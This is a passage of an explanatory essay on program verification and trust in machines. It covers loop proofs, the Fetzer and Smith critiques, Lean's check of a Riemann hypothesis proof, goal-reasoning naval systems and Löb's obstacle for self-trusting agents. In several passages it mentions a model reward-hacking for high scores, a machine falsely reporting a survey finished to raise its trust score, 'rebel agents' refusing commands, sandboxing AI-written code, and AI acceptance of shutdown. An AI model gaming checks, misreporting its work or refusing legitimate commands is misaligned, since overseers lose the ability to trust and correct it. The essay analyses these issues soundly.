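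For n = 4, the program reaches that test five times:

| i | s | Sum from 1 to i |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (nothing to add yet) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 + 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 + 2 + 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 |

The proof for every n goes like this:

1. The invariant is true at the start, because i and s are both 0 and the precondition guarantees that 0 ≤ n.
2. Each pass through the loop keeps it true. The program enters the loop only if i < n, so adding 1 to i cannot take it past n. The program then adds the new i to s, which makes s the sum up to i again.
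3. The loop ends, because n − i is a whole number that shrinks by 1 on each pass until it reaches 0.
4. When the loop ends, i < n is false. Since i ≤ n is still true, i must equal n, so s is the sum from 1 to n.

If the loop condition were "i ≤ n", the program would write 15 for n = 4. The proof would fail at step 2, because a pass that began with i equal to n would take i past n. For n = 2.5, the program writes 6, but the proof doesn't apply because 2.5 violates the precondition.

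In *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, traces the method to Alan Turing and John von Neumann. Each used it to prove a small program correct before Robert Floyd published the general method in 1967. McCarthy says the aim was to replace testing with proofs that a computer can check. No step of the proof requires the machine to know what a sum is.

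### The program and the machine

The proof assumes that numbers can be arbitrarily large, but a machine can only store numbers up to some limit. Suppose a chip stores s, the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n, in eight bits, so it counts up to 255 and then starts again from 0. For n = 22 it correctly gives 253, but for n = 23 it gives 20 instead of 276, even though the proof contains no mistake.

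The philosopher James Fetzer based a general objection on this kind of gap. *Program verification* (1988) argues that the idea of verifying programs depends on an ambiguity between algorithms and programs. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program is a causal model of that structure, and no proof can guarantee how a physical thing will perform.

Ardis, Basili and eight other computer scientists (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published it. They said that nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee, and that researchers had applied formal methods to compilers, operating systems and hardware as well as to abstract programs. Fetzer replied that the computer scientists Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had promised something very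 like one. He also distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but doesn't apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but isn't conclusive.

Both sides have a point about the eight-bit chip. An engineer could redo the proof using the chip's own arithmetic and add the precondition n ≤ 22. That would deal with the wrong answer for 23, but not with a chip that overheats. McCarthy accepted that machines fail, and remarked that people would be much better off if that were the usual reason programs didn't meet their specifications. He considered verification a branch of applied mathematics, and Fetzer wrote in an online discussion that he had always accepted that it could be one. They seem to have disagreed less about what a proof can do than about whether anyone had exaggerated it.

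Turner distinguishes mathematical correctness from empirical correctness. A proof can show that a chip's arithmetic is correct, but people have to test whether the chip overheats.

### The model and the world

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The Moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The officers who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

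Brian Cantwell Smith argues in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that a proof of the warning program would not have prevented the false alarm. Designers write both a program and its specification in terms of a model, which leaves out most of the world. Traffic lights, for example, may depend on a model in which every vehicle contains enough metal to set off a detector under the road, so they don't respond to bicycles. A proof shows that the program meets its specification, so it cannot reveal that the model behind both leaves out the Moon. A simulation may not reveal the omission either, because people build simulations from the same kind of model.

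McCarthy proposed writing two specifications for any program that deals with the world. He took their names, "illocutionary" and "perlocutionary", from the philosophy of language, which distinguishes commanding someone to do something from getting them to do it. For a program that controls landings at an airport, the illocutionary specification covers the messages the program sends pilots, given the signals it receives. One can prove from the program's text that it meets this specification. The perlocutionary specification is that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on the sensors, the radio and the pilots. One can prove that the program meets this one too, but only by assuming a theory of how pilots and aircraft behave.

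At Taum Sauk, the illocutionary specification would have been that the last pump stops when the reading reaches the cut-off, three feet below the lowest point of the wall. An engineer could also have proved that, ignoring the time a pump takes to stop, the water will stay below the top of the wall as long as the reading is less than three feet too low. The proof would still have been valid on the night of the breach, but it would not have applied, because the reading was about four feet too low. McCarthy's division therefore doesn't remove Smith's problem, but it does require somebody to write down the condition about the reading, and an engineer who had seen that condition might have inspected the pipes.

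### From intention to specification

Smith also describes a program that splits a number into factors. The specification requires the program, given C, to produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, then tries 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. The programmer adds that neither answer may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Requiring both answers to be greater than 1 would fix this, but then no program could meet the specification for 13. The specification would also need a precondition that C is not prime.

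Smith concludes that a "proof of correctness" shows only that two formal descriptions are consistent, and that computer scientists should stop calling this correctness. He grants that attempting a proof is still useful, because it makes people set out their model in detail and they often find mistakes. But somebody had to know what factoring was for to see that 1 and 14 was a bad answer for 14. In *Letter to the Editor* (1979), a reader with ten years' experience of statistical software made a similar distinction between errors in programs and errors in specifications, and could not remember one case in which a proof would have helped.

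A proof cannot show that a specification matches the intention behind it, because proofs relate formal statements and an intention is not a formal statement. Writing the intention down formally produces another specification, which may also fail to match what the person meant. At some point a person has to read a statement and judge that it is right.

McCarthy recommends making this judgement easier with redundant specifications, which state what somebody wants in more than one way. Suppose the hospital asks for an average delivery time of at most 4 minutes, and also for every urgent medicine to arrive within 15 minutes. An engineer who tries to prove that the first requirement guarantees the second will fail, because a robot that declines requests from the distant ward can average 3 minutes and never deliver there. The failed proof would reveal the problem before any patient went without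 an antibiotic. But comparing the two requirements won't reveal the problem of empty desks if neither mentions them.

The computer scientist Peter Naur went further, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thought programmers need a shared theory of their program, which they may never fully write down, and that this theory is more fundamental than the specification. They rely on it when the program turns out not to solve the problem and they have to change it.

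### Proofs that nobody reads

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) raised a different objection, arguing that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians discuss it, rewrite its proof, generalise it and use it elsewhere. Publishing a proof is only a step towards that trust. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before somebody found the flaw. In 1945 Hans Rademacher mistakenly thought he had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and *Time* magazine announced it.

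They argued that proofs about programs are too long and dull to go through this process, since nobody is eager to tell a colleague about one. People would have to believe such proofs blindly or not at all, so they concluded that verification was "bound to fail". McCarthy answered that verification belongs to mathematics, not sociology, and that checking by computer could greatly increase confidence in a system. In *a polemical overreach* (2019), Lipton reported that their paper was due to appear in a collection of classics, although a colleague of the editor thought it too polemical to include.

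The Riemann hypothesis has since provided a good test of the argument. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Nobody could have read it all in a day, but the next day the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct.

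De Millo and colleagues were therefore right that confidence in a proof takes a community, but wrong that an unreadable proof cannot win it. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities report that dozens of people compiled the code and that several independently written programs checked the result. Two of these programs come with a proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. This partly answers the old worry about who verifies the verifier. That worry matters because Lean has had at least one soundness bug, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean.

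### What Lean checked and what people checked

None of these checkers understands number theory. A checker confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and it would check a theorem about card games the same way. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in the proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

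Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered all the surrounding mathematics. People can therefore have excellent grounds for trusting a result even if the checker understands nothing and the author has more to learn.

Somebody did have to understand the statement. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version says that for every complex number s:

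If ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every natural number n, then the real part of s is ½.

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, and −2, −4, −6 and so on are its "trivial" zeros, which the hypothesis excludes. The formula excludes the right zeros only because Lean's natural numbers start at 0 by convention, so −2(n + 1) starts at −2. If they started at 1, the expression would start at −4. The zero at −2 would then be a counterexample, and the formal statement would be false even if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

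The same convention can also make a statement false. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. It looks right but is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it. A mistake that made the statement trivially true would be more dangerous. If somebody meant to add the condition a > 0 but typed a < 0, Lean would accept a very short proof, because no natural number is below zero.

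According to the communities' notice, experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), well before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have tailored it to the proof. The same project proved Dirichlet's theorem, a known result about prime numbers, which is some evidence that its definitions work as intended. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's statement.

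Other results are harder to match with their formal statements. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Among the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. The relevant definitions for another company's proof of the classification of finite simple groups take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena had not met anybody who claimed to have checked them all. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, presumably because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably have made the theorem false.

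A formal statement can also be clear and still not be the one people wanted. OpenAI described a result in Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, as covering part of a famous prize problem. Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the problem's official description excludes this kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results. Rerunning the Lean code would not settle that disagreement.

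This step is about as easy as it gets for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians have agreed for over a century on what it means. A hospital that wants patients to get their medicines when they need them has no agreed statement of that goal to start from.

### Agents whose beliefs and goals are written down

Some agents store their beliefs and goals as explicit data and choose actions by rules that people can read. The computer scientists Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster have developed a way to verify what such an agent chooses to do given its beliefs, but not what happens afterwards. The usual technique is model checking, in which a program explores every state the agent could be in, or enough of them to cover the rest.

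Suppose the delivery robot has the goal of delivering an antibiotic and four beliefs, each either true or false: that the medicine is on board, that the lift works, that somebody is at the desk, and that its battery is low. This gives 2⁴, or 16, combinations. The hospital wants to establish that:

Whenever the robot believes that the desk is empty, it does not choose to leave the medicine there.

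The checker works out what the robot would choose in each of the 16 cases. In 8 of them, the robot believes that the desk is empty. Suppose the programmers added a rule that a robot with a low battery must put down its load and go to the charger. In 4 of those 8 cases the battery is low, and in 2 of those 4 the robot is carrying the medicine and leaves it. The checker reports both cases. The programmers can then change the rule, run all 16 cases again and know that no exception remains. With 20 such beliefs there would be 1,048,576 combinations, too many to check by hand but not by computer.

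Such a proof is better than testing because nobody has to think of the low-battery case in advance. It also covers what the agent decides, which is what people most want to know. It can rule out the agent choosing to do harm, provided that somebody has specified the harm and the agent represents it.

The proof does not show that the robot's beliefs are true. Suppose a nurse hangs a coat over the chair and the robot's camera mistakes it for a person. The robot believes that somebody is at the desk, so it drops off the antibiotic and leaves, and everything the checker established is still true. If the robot comes to an empty desk 2,000 times a year and makes this mistake on one in every 200 of those visits, it will leave 10 medicines with nobody. To reduce that number, the hospital has to test the camera, not the rules.

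The check also does not show that the robot understands its goal. The checker would return the same result if every belief had a meaningless name. The people who read the result connect it to the ward.

### Systems whose goals are not written down

Training a language model produces billions of numbers, and whatever the model aims at depends on how they work together, so a checker has no list of beliefs and goals to read. Researchers can still prove some things about learned systems. For example, an artificial neuron might take inputs a and b and output 2a − b, or 0 if that is negative. If a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6, the output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. A robot that brakes whenever the output is above 1 will therefore brake for every input in those ranges. Researchers can compute such limits for a whole network, though the limits tend to become looser with each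 layer.

Size is only part of the difficulty. To prove that a robot controlled by a learned system never leaves medicines at an empty desk, somebody would have to define which camera images show an empty desk in terms of their pixel values. Nobody knows how to write that definition, which is why the designers used a system that learns. The explicit agent avoided this problem by starting from the belief that the desk was empty, but a learned system may have no single part that corresponds to that belief.

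One response is to verify what a learned system produces rather than the system itself. The Riemann hypothesis is the most striking example so far. Mathematicians could check Claude's proof without finding out whether Claude understood the zeta function or wanted to give a correct proof. They also did not trust the code, so the final checks ran on an exported copy that could not run any malicious instructions hidden in the original. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at 13 million lines of Lean that its AI had written for Fermat's Last Theorem, the author first put them in a sandbox so they could not damage the rest of the computer.

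AI has also made formal proofs much faster to produce. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can pack, took about 20 years of human work. The one for Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days. If the same happens with proofs about software, a hospital could ask a model to write the robot's delivery program and prove that the program meets the specification, and the model's goals would matter much less.

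But this would make the specification matter more. In Smith's example, the answers 1 and 14 came from an ordinary programming mistake. A model that has learned to get high scores by any available route, as o3 apparently had, might look for such answers, and a proof checker would accept them if the specification allowed them. People have to specify what they want proved more carefully as models get better at finding proofs.

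Checking the product also works only if people can inspect it before using it. An agent that sends messages and moves medicines all day acts without waiting for inspection. Its developers could put a small verified program between the model and the robot's drawer to keep the drawer locked unless a nurse had just scanned a badge. The proof would cover the lock regardless of the model's beliefs or goals, but it would not ensure that the robot went to a distant ward when sent there.

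## Systems that reason about and change their own goals

The delivery robot's programmers had settled what it was to do before it set off, so a checker could go through every combination of its beliefs. For some machines, nobody can settle this in advance. An uncrewed submarine may be out of contact with its operators for weeks, and if it encounters something they didn't plan for, it must decide for itself whether to carry on. Computer scientists call deliberation about which goals to adopt, change or drop "goal reasoning".

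*Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) describes several systems that Aha's group at the US Naval Research Laboratory built to reason about and change their own goals. Aha thinks the case for goal reasoning is strongest where operators are sometimes out of reach, though it can also be useful when they are available. Goal reasoning is useful only if designers cannot say in advance which goal suits every situation. If they could, the machine would only have to look up its goal, much as LOOK-UP did with falling objects.

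Goal reasoning also requires more trust than giving a machine a fixed goal. Aha's group points out that people who let a machine reason about its goals must trust it to choose those goals as well as to achieve them.

### A submarine in Chesapeake Bay

The group's simpler model, goal-driven autonomy, is a cycle of four steps. The group tested it on a 19-kilogram submarine in Chesapeake Bay. The operators gave the submarine the goals of reaching a starting point, surveying a region as if looking for mines, and returning to where it was launched. Its planner worked out a series of actions and predicted what the submarine should observe after each one. The cycle then went like this:

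1. Detect a discrepancy. The submarine compares what it observes with what the planner predicted. On the way to the survey region it picks up engine noise, which the planner had not predicted.
2. Explain the discrepancy. The submarine searches for an event that would account for the noise and concludes that another vessel is within range. If it also picks up sonar pings, it concludes that the vessel is hostile.
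3. Nominate goals. A rule proposes retreating to a safe point if there is a hostile vessel nearby. For engine noise alone, no rule proposes anything.
4. Select among the goals. Retreating has a higher priority than surveying, so the planner makes a plan for retreating. When the pings stop, the submarine concludes that the hostile vessel has gone and resumes the survey.

The submarine responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in all six trials in the bay, three of which included pings. The other vessel was simulated even in the bay, where the sea was calm. The trials show that the cycle can run on a small onboard computer, but they did not test whether the submarine would recognise a real ship.

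In an earlier test, the software controlling an underwater vehicle lost track of the vehicle's motion, and the vehicle strayed well off course. The goal reasoner received no report of this, so it had no discrepancy to explain. The controller at Taum Sauk had a similar weakness because it could respond only to the readings it received.

The second step can also go wrong when the readings are right. Aha mentions that in 2010 the US Navy lost four underwater vehicles, together worth a million dollars, and found them only after an intense search. If the searchers had used active sonar, a vehicle with the rule about pings would have taken them for enemies and retreated, even though it followed all four steps correctly.

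A more elaborate version controlled fighter aircraft in simulated four-against-four battles. In 200 battles against a program designed with the help of former fighter pilots, it won 165 and lost 5. It also beat versions of itself in which the researchers had simplified one component, such as the one that manages goals. This is good evidence that goal reasoning can make a machine more capable. There is less evidence about trust, though pilots who led teams of these simulated aircraft gave generally positive assessments.

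Some planning researchers suspect that the right kind of planner would work just as well without a separate goal reasoner. Designers could give the submarine the single goal of surveying the region without getting caught, and treat the retreat as part of the plan. It would behave the same way, but nobody would say it had changed its goal. Häggström would presumably prefer this description, since he thinks a goal that a machine gives up for something better was never its final goal. The choice of description matters less to the operators than knowing when the submarine will abandon the survey.

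### Choosing a goal without a rule for it

The rules in the third step cover only situations that somebody foresaw, which is awkward for a machine whose job is to cope with the others. Another system from Aha's group, called M-ARTUE, does without such rules and uses three general "motivators" instead:

- Social: pursuing goals that operators or teammates have set. This becomes more urgent the longer the machine goes without achieving one.
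- Opportunity: conserving resources and keeping options open. This becomes more urgent as either runs low.
- Exploration: reaching states that the machine has not been in before. This starts out urgent and becomes less so.

For each possible goal g, the planner works out a plan and the series of states X that the machine would expect to pass through. Each motivator m then has a fitness f, for how well those states would serve it, and an urgency u, which depends on the machine's current state s. The machine chooses the goal with the highest score:

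score(g) = Σ uₘ(s) × fₘ(X)

The sum is over the three motivators. Suppose that a submarine has just started work, with urgencies of 0.2 for social, 0.3 for opportunity and 0.9 for exploration. Some hours later, having achieved nothing its operators asked for, it has urgencies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. With made-up fitness values, its scores might be:

| Goal | Social fitness | Opportunity fitness | Exploration fitness | Score at the start | Score later |
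|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the operators' survey | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 1.02 |
| Visit an unmapped trench | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Drift and save power | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

The first score for the survey, for example, is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.47. The submarine therefore visits the trench before doing the survey. The designers intended something like this, because a machine that explores early has more information when it pursues its other goals. Operators who didn't know about the weights might reasonably conclude that the submarine was ignoring them.

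The group tested M-ARTUE in a simulation of Mars, where it had to guide up to three rovers past hazards to their destinations within a fixed number of actions. At three levels of difficulty, it did about as well as ARTUE, the group's earlier system, which used hand-written rules for choosing goals. Using motivators instead saved the designers work. The test did not measure whether people would trust the rovers more.

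The group has suggested adding a fourth motivator, for earning operators' trust. It had already built a robot that estimated from its own performance whether people's trust in it was rising or falling, and changed its behaviour when trust seemed to be falling. This worked in limited simulations, but only for a robot with a fixed goal. The proposal has the same drawback as rewarding a machine for its users' good opinion, because a submarine might raise its trust score by reporting that a survey is finished before it is.

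### Showing operators the reasons

In *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy*, Abbass, Scholz and Reid (2018) argue that stating a machine's goals can help people trust it, because its behaviour may be hard to explain while its goals are simpler. Aha's group worked on an interface that states the goals of a simulated ground vehicle accompanying a squad of soldiers. The vehicle infers its teammates' goals from what they do and say. For instance, if the soldiers suddenly retreat, the vehicle can conclude that they have seen a threat, and join the retreat.

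The interface uses icons to show what the vehicle is doing (including its location and current goal), the factors that led it to choose that goal, and its predictions, such as how much fuel it will have left. According to Aha, researchers found that an interface like this can increase operators' awareness of the situation and their trust in the agent's decisions.

More trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. Aha says the aim is for people to calibrate their trust, so a test would have to include decisions that the agent gets wrong. If the interface works, operators should trust those decisions less than the others. An operator who saw that the submarine was retreating because of a "hostile vessel", and knew that the vessel belonged to a search party, could call the submarine back. But the submarine has to reason about its goals mainly when it is under water and out of contact,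 and nobody can see the display then.

### Guarantees about how a machine pursues a goal

In the group's second model, goal refinement, each goal goes through a life cycle. The system formulates the goal, selects it, generates possible plans for it, commits to one and carries it out. Along the way, it adds constraints to the goal, such as a deadline. If something goes wrong, it can repair the plan, make a new one, or put the goal off.

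The group applied this model to a simulated disaster in which two vehicles search an airport and two office buildings for a missing official. The system measures its uncertainty about each place by the length of the search path the vehicles have not yet covered. If they fall behind the worst progress the plan allows for, it checks whether the search is finished or has broken a constraint. If neither is true, it adjusts the plan. This makes each decision easy to explain, but a vehicle with a fogged lens could cover the whole path, bring the uncertainty down to zero and miss the official. Aha accepts that tracking the area the sensors had covered would be more accurate.

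The system also offers a guarantee. Once it has chosen a goal, it passes a command to a small controller in each vehicle, which another program has built from a specification of the form:

φₑ → φₛ

Here φₑ is what the designers assume about the environment, and φₛ is what the vehicle must do. The specification can include rules that must never be broken, such as "If fuel is low, head for the base", and conditions the vehicle must keep coming back to, such as "Search the airport". The program that builds the controller ensures that, whatever the vehicle's sensors report, it will satisfy φₛ as long as φₑ holds.

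This is better than testing the vehicle on a few flights, but if φₑ is false, the whole formula is true whatever the vehicle does. For example, if the designers assumed that a vehicle heading for the base always gets there, the guarantee no longer covers the vehicle when a storm pushes it back. The method also becomes impractical for large teams, so the system has to assign tasks to vehicles before it builds the controllers.

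The guarantee also covers only how the system pursues a goal, not which goal it chooses. The system could send both vehicles to the airport while the official was in an office building, and each would search the airport exactly as the specification required. Goal reasoning calls for extra trust in the system's choice of goals, but this architecture provides no proof about that choice.

### Whether these systems understand their goals

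All these systems store their goals as data. In the air-combat system, a goal is a list of numbers, one for each of several "desires" such as staying safe or disrupting the enemy's movements. Anything that understands a goal must store it somehow, so storing goals as data doesn't by itself show that a system lacks understanding. It is more useful to ask what the system can do with the data, and the answer differs across the four abilities.

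The search system can detect success, at least by its own measure, and the planners in all these systems predict which actions will serve a goal. The planners can do this in conditions nobody listed in advance, provided their model of the vehicle and its surroundings is accurate.

The submarine can explain why anyone wants its goal only slightly better than the delivery robot can. It can trace its retreat to a hostile vessel and the vessel to the pings, but the explanation stops at a rule. The submarine therefore could not work out whether to retreat from a friendly ship that pinged, or whether a survey that would save lives was worth the risk of capture. M-ARTUE can trace its choice of the survey to its operators, who set that goal and have waited a long time for it. But the survey's urgency would rise in the same way if the operators had lost interest and forgotten to cancel it.

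The fourth ability, noticing when a stated goal doesn't match what people wanted, is mostly absent. The submarine detects differences between its observations and its planner's predictions, but it has nothing to compare its goals with. It would detect that the water in the survey region was shallower than expected, but not that somebody had typed in the wrong region.

Aha's group has proposed "rebel agents" that would need more of this ability. A rebel agent could object to or refuse a command, for example because it had information its operator lacked or because the command raised an ethical problem. It might then suggest another goal and explain why. The group expects that rebelling could lower an operator's trust, or raise it if the objection proved to be a good one. Abbass and colleagues go further and call refusal an important requirement for trust when, for instance, the machine is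 aware that an action would be illegal.

A machine with this kind of authority could depart from its rules, which Turing's human computer was not allowed to do. It could also refuse a good command for a bad reason. Aha calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained" and says more research is needed to ensure that such a machine's decisions match what its operators intend.

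One recent proposal leaves more of that comparison to people. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) ask why capable AI models remain hard to use in open institutions, and recommend "intent compilation", turning a partly specified human purpose into something that people can inspect. For the submarine, this might be a list of the conditions under which it would give up the survey. An operator who read "any vessel using sonar" could see what was wrong with that condition before the submarine left, even though the submarine would understand its goal no better than before.

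### When an agent has to trust its successor

An agent that can change its goals may also be able to change its program or write a better one to replace it. It then has to decide whether to trust the result. Researchers say that an agent "tiles" if it produces successors that share its important properties. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, trusting a successor in the purely logical version of the problem means being able to prove that everything the successor concludes will be true.

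Suppose an agent acts only after proving that the action is safe. Its proofs use a theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic. The agent wants to hand over to a successor that also acts only on proofs in T, but is faster and can find longer ones. It can't approve the successor's actions one by one, because if it could work them all out, it wouldn't need the successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who first set out the problem, made it a principle that an account of trust must allow for this limit.

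The agent therefore needs a general assurance that if T proves an action safe, the action is safe. With □p for "T proves p", it needs T to prove this for every p:

□p → p

This looks harmless, since nobody would use T without believing what it proves. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves □p → p, then T proves p itself. His proof relies on three facts about any theory like T:

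- If T proves a sentence, then T also proves that it does so.
- T proves that if □(p → q) and □p are both true, so is □q.
- T proves that □p implies □□p.

It also uses a sentence L that amounts to "If T proves this sentence, then p". T can express this because arithmetic lets it refer to sentences by number. T therefore proves that L is equivalent to □L → p, and the rest follows:

1. T proves L → (□L → p), from the definition of L.
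2. So T proves □L → (□□L → □p), by the first two facts.
3. T proves □L → □□L, by the third fact.
4. So T proves □L → □p, from steps 2 and 3.
5. T proves □p → p, which is the assurance that the agent wanted.
6. So T proves □L → p, from steps 4 and 5.
7. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
8. So T proves □L, by the first fact.
9. So T proves p, from steps 6 and 8.

If p is "0 = 1", then T proves that 0 = 1 and is inconsistent. If the agent asks for the assurance only where p is a claim that some action is safe, T can still prove that any action is safe. For example, if p is "It is safe to leave the antibiotic at an empty desk", the same nine steps prove p. The agent would therefore approve of every action, and so of every successor.

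*Comparing Payor & Löb* sums up the pessimistic reading of Löb's theorem: "The only case where we can have trust is the trivial case: belief." T cannot prove that its proof of p would be reliable unless it can already prove p.

The theorem can also help agents cooperate. Imagine two programs, each of which cooperates if it can prove in T that the other will. Let p be "Both programs cooperate". If T proves p, then each program can prove that the other cooperates, so both do. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves □p → p, and by Löb's theorem it proves p. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives a version of the theorem for programs with limited memory and time, so the result doesn't require unlimited computing power. However, it works because the programs' own proofs make p true, whereas proving that an empty desk is a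 safe place for an antibiotic doesn't make it safe.

### Ways round the theorem

One response is to use a series of theories instead of one. T₁ contains everything in T₀ plus the assurance that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ does the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, because Löb's theorem only prevents a theory from giving this assurance about itself. But after ten handovers the agent uses T₀ and can't approve a successor. Each successor also has a weaker theory than the one before. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* points out that this looks like a serious problem for people who want to build a machine that reasons better than they do.

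The agent could instead treat its confidence in T as a belief about T that is not part of T. A reader of *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* objected that this only produces a stronger system. The agent could then trust others that used T, but not those that also shared its belief about T, so it still couldn't trust itself. Another approach keeps the same theory from each agent to its successor by having the theory refer to a number that it never specifies. According to a comment on *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, such an agent can always approve successors like itself. However, it can accept only a slightly weakened form of what its successor proves.

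Another approach replaces proof with probability. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. That year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that such an agent can have almost complete knowledge of its own beliefs. If it gives a sentence a probability between a and b, it can be certain that it does so. For example, if it thinks a delivery has a 70% chance of arriving on time, it can be certain that its estimate is between 69.9% and 70.1%.

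The agent gives up exact self-knowledge. Consider the sentence "My probability for this sentence is less than 1". If the agent gave this sentence a probability of 0.9, it would be certain that its probability was below 0.95, and therefore that the sentence was true. Its probability would then be 1, not 0.9. The same happens with any other number below 1, so the probability has to be 1. The agent is then certain that its probability is less than 1, and also that it is more than 0.999 or any other number below 1. The agent is wrong about its own probability, but by less than any amount it could state. A bigger drawback, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note in *Understanding Trust*, is that no real computer could carry out this kind of reasoning.

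Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is meant for machines that have not had time to work everything out. It starts from an old argument about betting. If a machine gives 60% to a sentence and 60% to its opposite, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the sentence is true, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is false. It will then spend $1.20 and get back $1. A bookmaker can exploit any machine whose probabilities are inconsistent in this way.

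However, the argument assumes that the machine knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real machine does. Logical induction requires only that nobody can exploit the machine *easily*. Suppose the machine keeps giving a 20% chance that some distant digit of π is a 7, but when it calculates these digits, only 10% of them are sevens. A trader who simply bet against sevens could make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. No efficiently computable strategy can do this to a logical inductor, so its estimates have to move towards 10%.

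Logical inductors also learn to make reasonable judgements about their own beliefs, which helps with self-trust. But the guarantees apply in the long run, and early on an inductor may believe almost anything, so a hospital that relied on one would not know how long to wait before trusting it. Logical induction also covers only what to believe, and Demski and colleagues say it does not yet support the kind of decision-making they want to combine with it.

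### Trusting a successor enough to leave it alone

Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts its later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that self. This definition does not mention proof, and it can also apply to a person's trust in a machine. For example, a hospital trusts its robot if it would leave the robot's program as it is. The hospital might leave the program alone out of ignorance, so the definition does not specify when such trust is justified.

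Some agents have good reason to modify themselves. Suppose somebody asks a machine twice to press a green or a red button, and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. The machine gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other occasion, its expected payoff is 0.2 × $10 = $2 for green and 0.8 × $5 = $4 for red. It therefore presses red both times and gets $5. If it rewrote itself beforehand to always press green, it would get $10.

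Demski and colleagues assume that the agent faces no problems of this kind, and that the world does not reward or punish it for how it thinks, only for what it does. They study agents that choose whatever they would have wanted to commit to before learning their situation, and prove that under these and some other conditions such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The argument goes roughly like this:

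1. Modifying itself to force some later action is worth the same to the agent as leaving itself alone and taking that action later anyway.
2. That is worth no more than leaving itself alone and taking the best action later.
3. The agent knows that its later self will choose an action by the same procedure, and expects that procedure to do as well as the best action would.
4. So modifying itself is not worth more than leaving itself alone.

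The agent doesn't have to know which action it will take, so it can trust a later self that it cannot predict. But the third step requires it to know how good the action will be, or at least not to underestimate how good. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They also allow each modification to change only one later action, which they accept is a severe restriction.

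A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption about chess-like foresight. Modifying itself can then look better to the agent than leaving itself alone, but only by as much as the agent underestimates the value of its later choice. If that error is at most $1, for example, the agent might modify itself for an apparent gain of up to $1. The agent stops modifying itself only if the error shrinks towards zero as it learns, which the follow-up does not guarantee.

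These theorems concern whether an agent will keep its properties, not whether the properties are worth keeping. A paper-clip machine that met the conditions would have as little reason to modify itself as a hospital robot that met them. Demski and colleagues therefore think that, for people deciding what to build, trust between humans and AI may matter even more than an AI's trust in itself. They also hope to learn when an AI would trust humans enough to let them change it or shut it down.

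### Trust between two learners

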